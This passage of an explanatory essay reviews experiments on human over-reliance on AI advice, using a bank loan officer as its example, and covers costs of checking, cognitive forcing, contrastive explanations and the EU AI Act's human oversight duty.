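An officer who is unsure about an application can also hold off on deciding, and ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model, and the researchers had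 picked questions that it almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a replication with prerecorded answers from the model, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically.

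| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat, money, with a reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

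Financial stakes had a modest effect. Among people with access to AI, they increased willingness to decline to answer only in the two experiments that reminded people of the stakes, and these people still declined far less often than those without AI. The stakes also led people with AI to ask for advice less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the repeat experiment) and give more right answers. Even so, by the payment rule, people in the repeat experiment who could consult the model lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, while those without it lost about three cents.

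Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. The data also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and people misjudge the model. In one experiment, participants playing for money rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 on average with AI and 38 without it. Under this payment rule, anyone more than 50% sure should answer. Many participants may therefore have made a sensible choice based on a badly mistaken belief about the model.

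Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who trusted the model weren't delegating sensibly, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to such a model had some reason to expect a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

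Their results on accuracy are harder to explain away. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to wrong answers on some questions they would have got right without it.

### When is a check worth the effort?

The film experiments did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. In the maze experiments mentioned earlier, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly varied how much effort checking took. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some people also saw the AI's proposed route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

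On small mazes, seeing the route drawn made no difference, because people could solve the maze about as easily as check the route. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people followed more wrong suggestions, and seeing the route reduced this. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the drawing with written directions ("left, up, right"). These contained the same information, but people had to trace the route through the maze themselves.

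The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, although only 15 people tried it. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a choice, which fits the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, (1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *c*. A drawn route lowers *c*, the effort of checking, and a bonus raises *L*, the loss from a mistake. The mazes were unusually favourable because every mistake was visible in the explanation, as a route that crossed a wall. A bank officer reading a model's list of reasons has no such visible sign of a mistake.

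### Why did money have opposite effects?

In the maze and film experiments, money made people rely on the AI less, because a bonus for right answers gave them a reason to doubt advice that might be wrong. In the loan experiment, the bonus depended on repayment, so people wanted the prediction more. They wanted the explanation less, because an explanation about race or gender couldn't help them pick the borrower more likely to repay.

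The condition for checking can include this if it has another term:

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *L* > *c* + *m*

Here *m* is what the person stands to lose by knowing the result. For people paid based on repayment, *d* was close to zero because the explanation was unlikely to correct a mistake about repayment. Raising *L* therefore added almost nothing to the left side, but it did raise *m*, since anyone who learned of the bias and acted on it would give up some of her expected bonus.

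In the film experiments, *m* was close to zero. Nobody has a moral reason to avoid learning the colour of a turtle.

The people who underbid for explanations were paid for accuracy and had nothing unpleasant to discover, but they underestimated *d*. A short guide helped them, while a larger bonus might not have helped much.

At the bank, then, a bonus for accurate decisions may encourage officers to check the software, but a bonus tied only to repaid loans may discourage them from finding out whether the software treats applicants fairly. The bank could also pay officers for catching unjustified refusals, though none of these experiments tested this.

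### Making people think before they accept

If officers don't question the software unprompted, the bank can design it so that they have to, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The officer might have to enter her own decision before she sees the score, or wait for the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that such measures significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations.

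According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in that experiment also followed correct advice less often, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Deciding first is not a reliable remedy by itself. In the apartment experiments, deciding first removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula but did not make seeing it an advantage. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided first, and people still followed at least 70% of the wrong recommendations.

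Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, looked for a way to get people thinking without making them answer twice. They asked 628 people to recommend exercises. For some, the software predicted what a typical person would choose and explained why its own choice was better. Others chose first, then saw the software's choice compared with theirs. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or how much they learned, but those who chose first felt less competent and less in control.

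People given explanations based on a predicted choice later did better at the task alone than people given ordinary explanations, and their assisted decisions were no less accurate. The bank could do the same with the decorator. If most officers would approve him because of his healthy accounts, the software could explain why it gives more weight to the gaps in his income. The study covered only short-term learning, so it can't show whether the gain would last.

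An explanation can also take the form of a question. Instead of "irregular income, high risk", the officer might read "his income is irregular, but does it follow that he will default?" Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims than ordinary explanations did. The result may not carry over to loans, because people can often find a gap in an argument by thinking about it, but an officer can't tell just by thinking whether someone will repay.

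Miller's "evaluative AI", proposed in 2023, drops the recommendation. The officer says which decision she is considering, and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. Buçinca and colleagues report that people tend to dislike receiving support after they have made a decision. They also report that a later interactive version, which let people revise their ideas as they saw the evidence, seemed to avoid this. That finding is about how people felt and doesn't show that they decided better. Dropping the recommendation also withholds useful information if the model is accurate, as does a debate that hides the model's own answer.

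A gentler option is to tell people only that a case deserves attention. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a study of people playing a game with AI support. Telling players what to do improved their immediate move most. Prompting them to think improved it less, but also improved their later moves. The warning about unusual flats in the apartment experiments was this kind of prompt.

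### Sources and questions from the model

Language models can also show their sources. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This may not matter for sources, since someone who has read the bank statement doesn't need to ask the model about it. It is more worrying for explanations, which can satisfy people without giving them anything to check.

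Clarifying questions from the model made people less careful, especially on topics it had asked about. In one scenario, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock herself, then suggest one that suited her answer but would arrive after her deadline, which it hadn't asked about. People accepted 60% of the faulty answers unchanged when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. They also felt less need to double-check.

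Zheng and colleagues think people treated a topic as settled once the assistant had asked about it, or were reassured to see their own preference in the answer. They suggest that software should run extra checks on the parts of the answer that cover those topics. This seems better than dropping the questions, which users liked and which may collect facts the model needs.

Scrutiny takes time. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article and so a weak source, reports a study in which 48 novice analysts saw alternatives to the analysis an AI agent had chosen. They deferred less to an extreme result but took about 138 seconds longer to review it. For an officer with 30 files a day, that would add more than an hour. The bank would do better to reserve such measures for files where the model is often wrong or the officer knows something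 relevant that the model lacks.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people have the chance to question high-risk systems. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can correctly interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the duty would probably cover the bank's software.

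The duty was to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, but the experiments suggest that many won't do it. A button that opens a list of reasons might help a supplier meet the requirement on interpretation, but more than half of the people in Chan's experiment declined to see an explanation. If the aim is to expose discrimination, the evidence favours showing the explanation automatically over offering it. Altiorem reports that the paper also discusses giving access to auditors, who could examine thousands of decisions and whose bonuses need not depend on the loans.

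Being able to override a model does not guarantee that people will reject its mistakes either. Participants in nearly all the experiments on advice were free to reject it, yet in many experiments they still followed most of the wrong advice. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of over-reliance, but a general awareness that something may be wrong might not be enough. After the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants recalled whether they had noticed each planted error. They had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the specific error, 90% where they had only suspected a problem, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. Their memories may be unreliable, but the pattern suggests that people need to know where the problem is before they act on it.

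Regulators could get better evidence of effective oversight by having the bank plant errors in a sample of old files and measure *r* and *w* for its own officers, with their usual time and bonuses. Even if two banks gave their officers the same explanations and the same override button, the test might show that only one bank's officers catch the model's mistakes.
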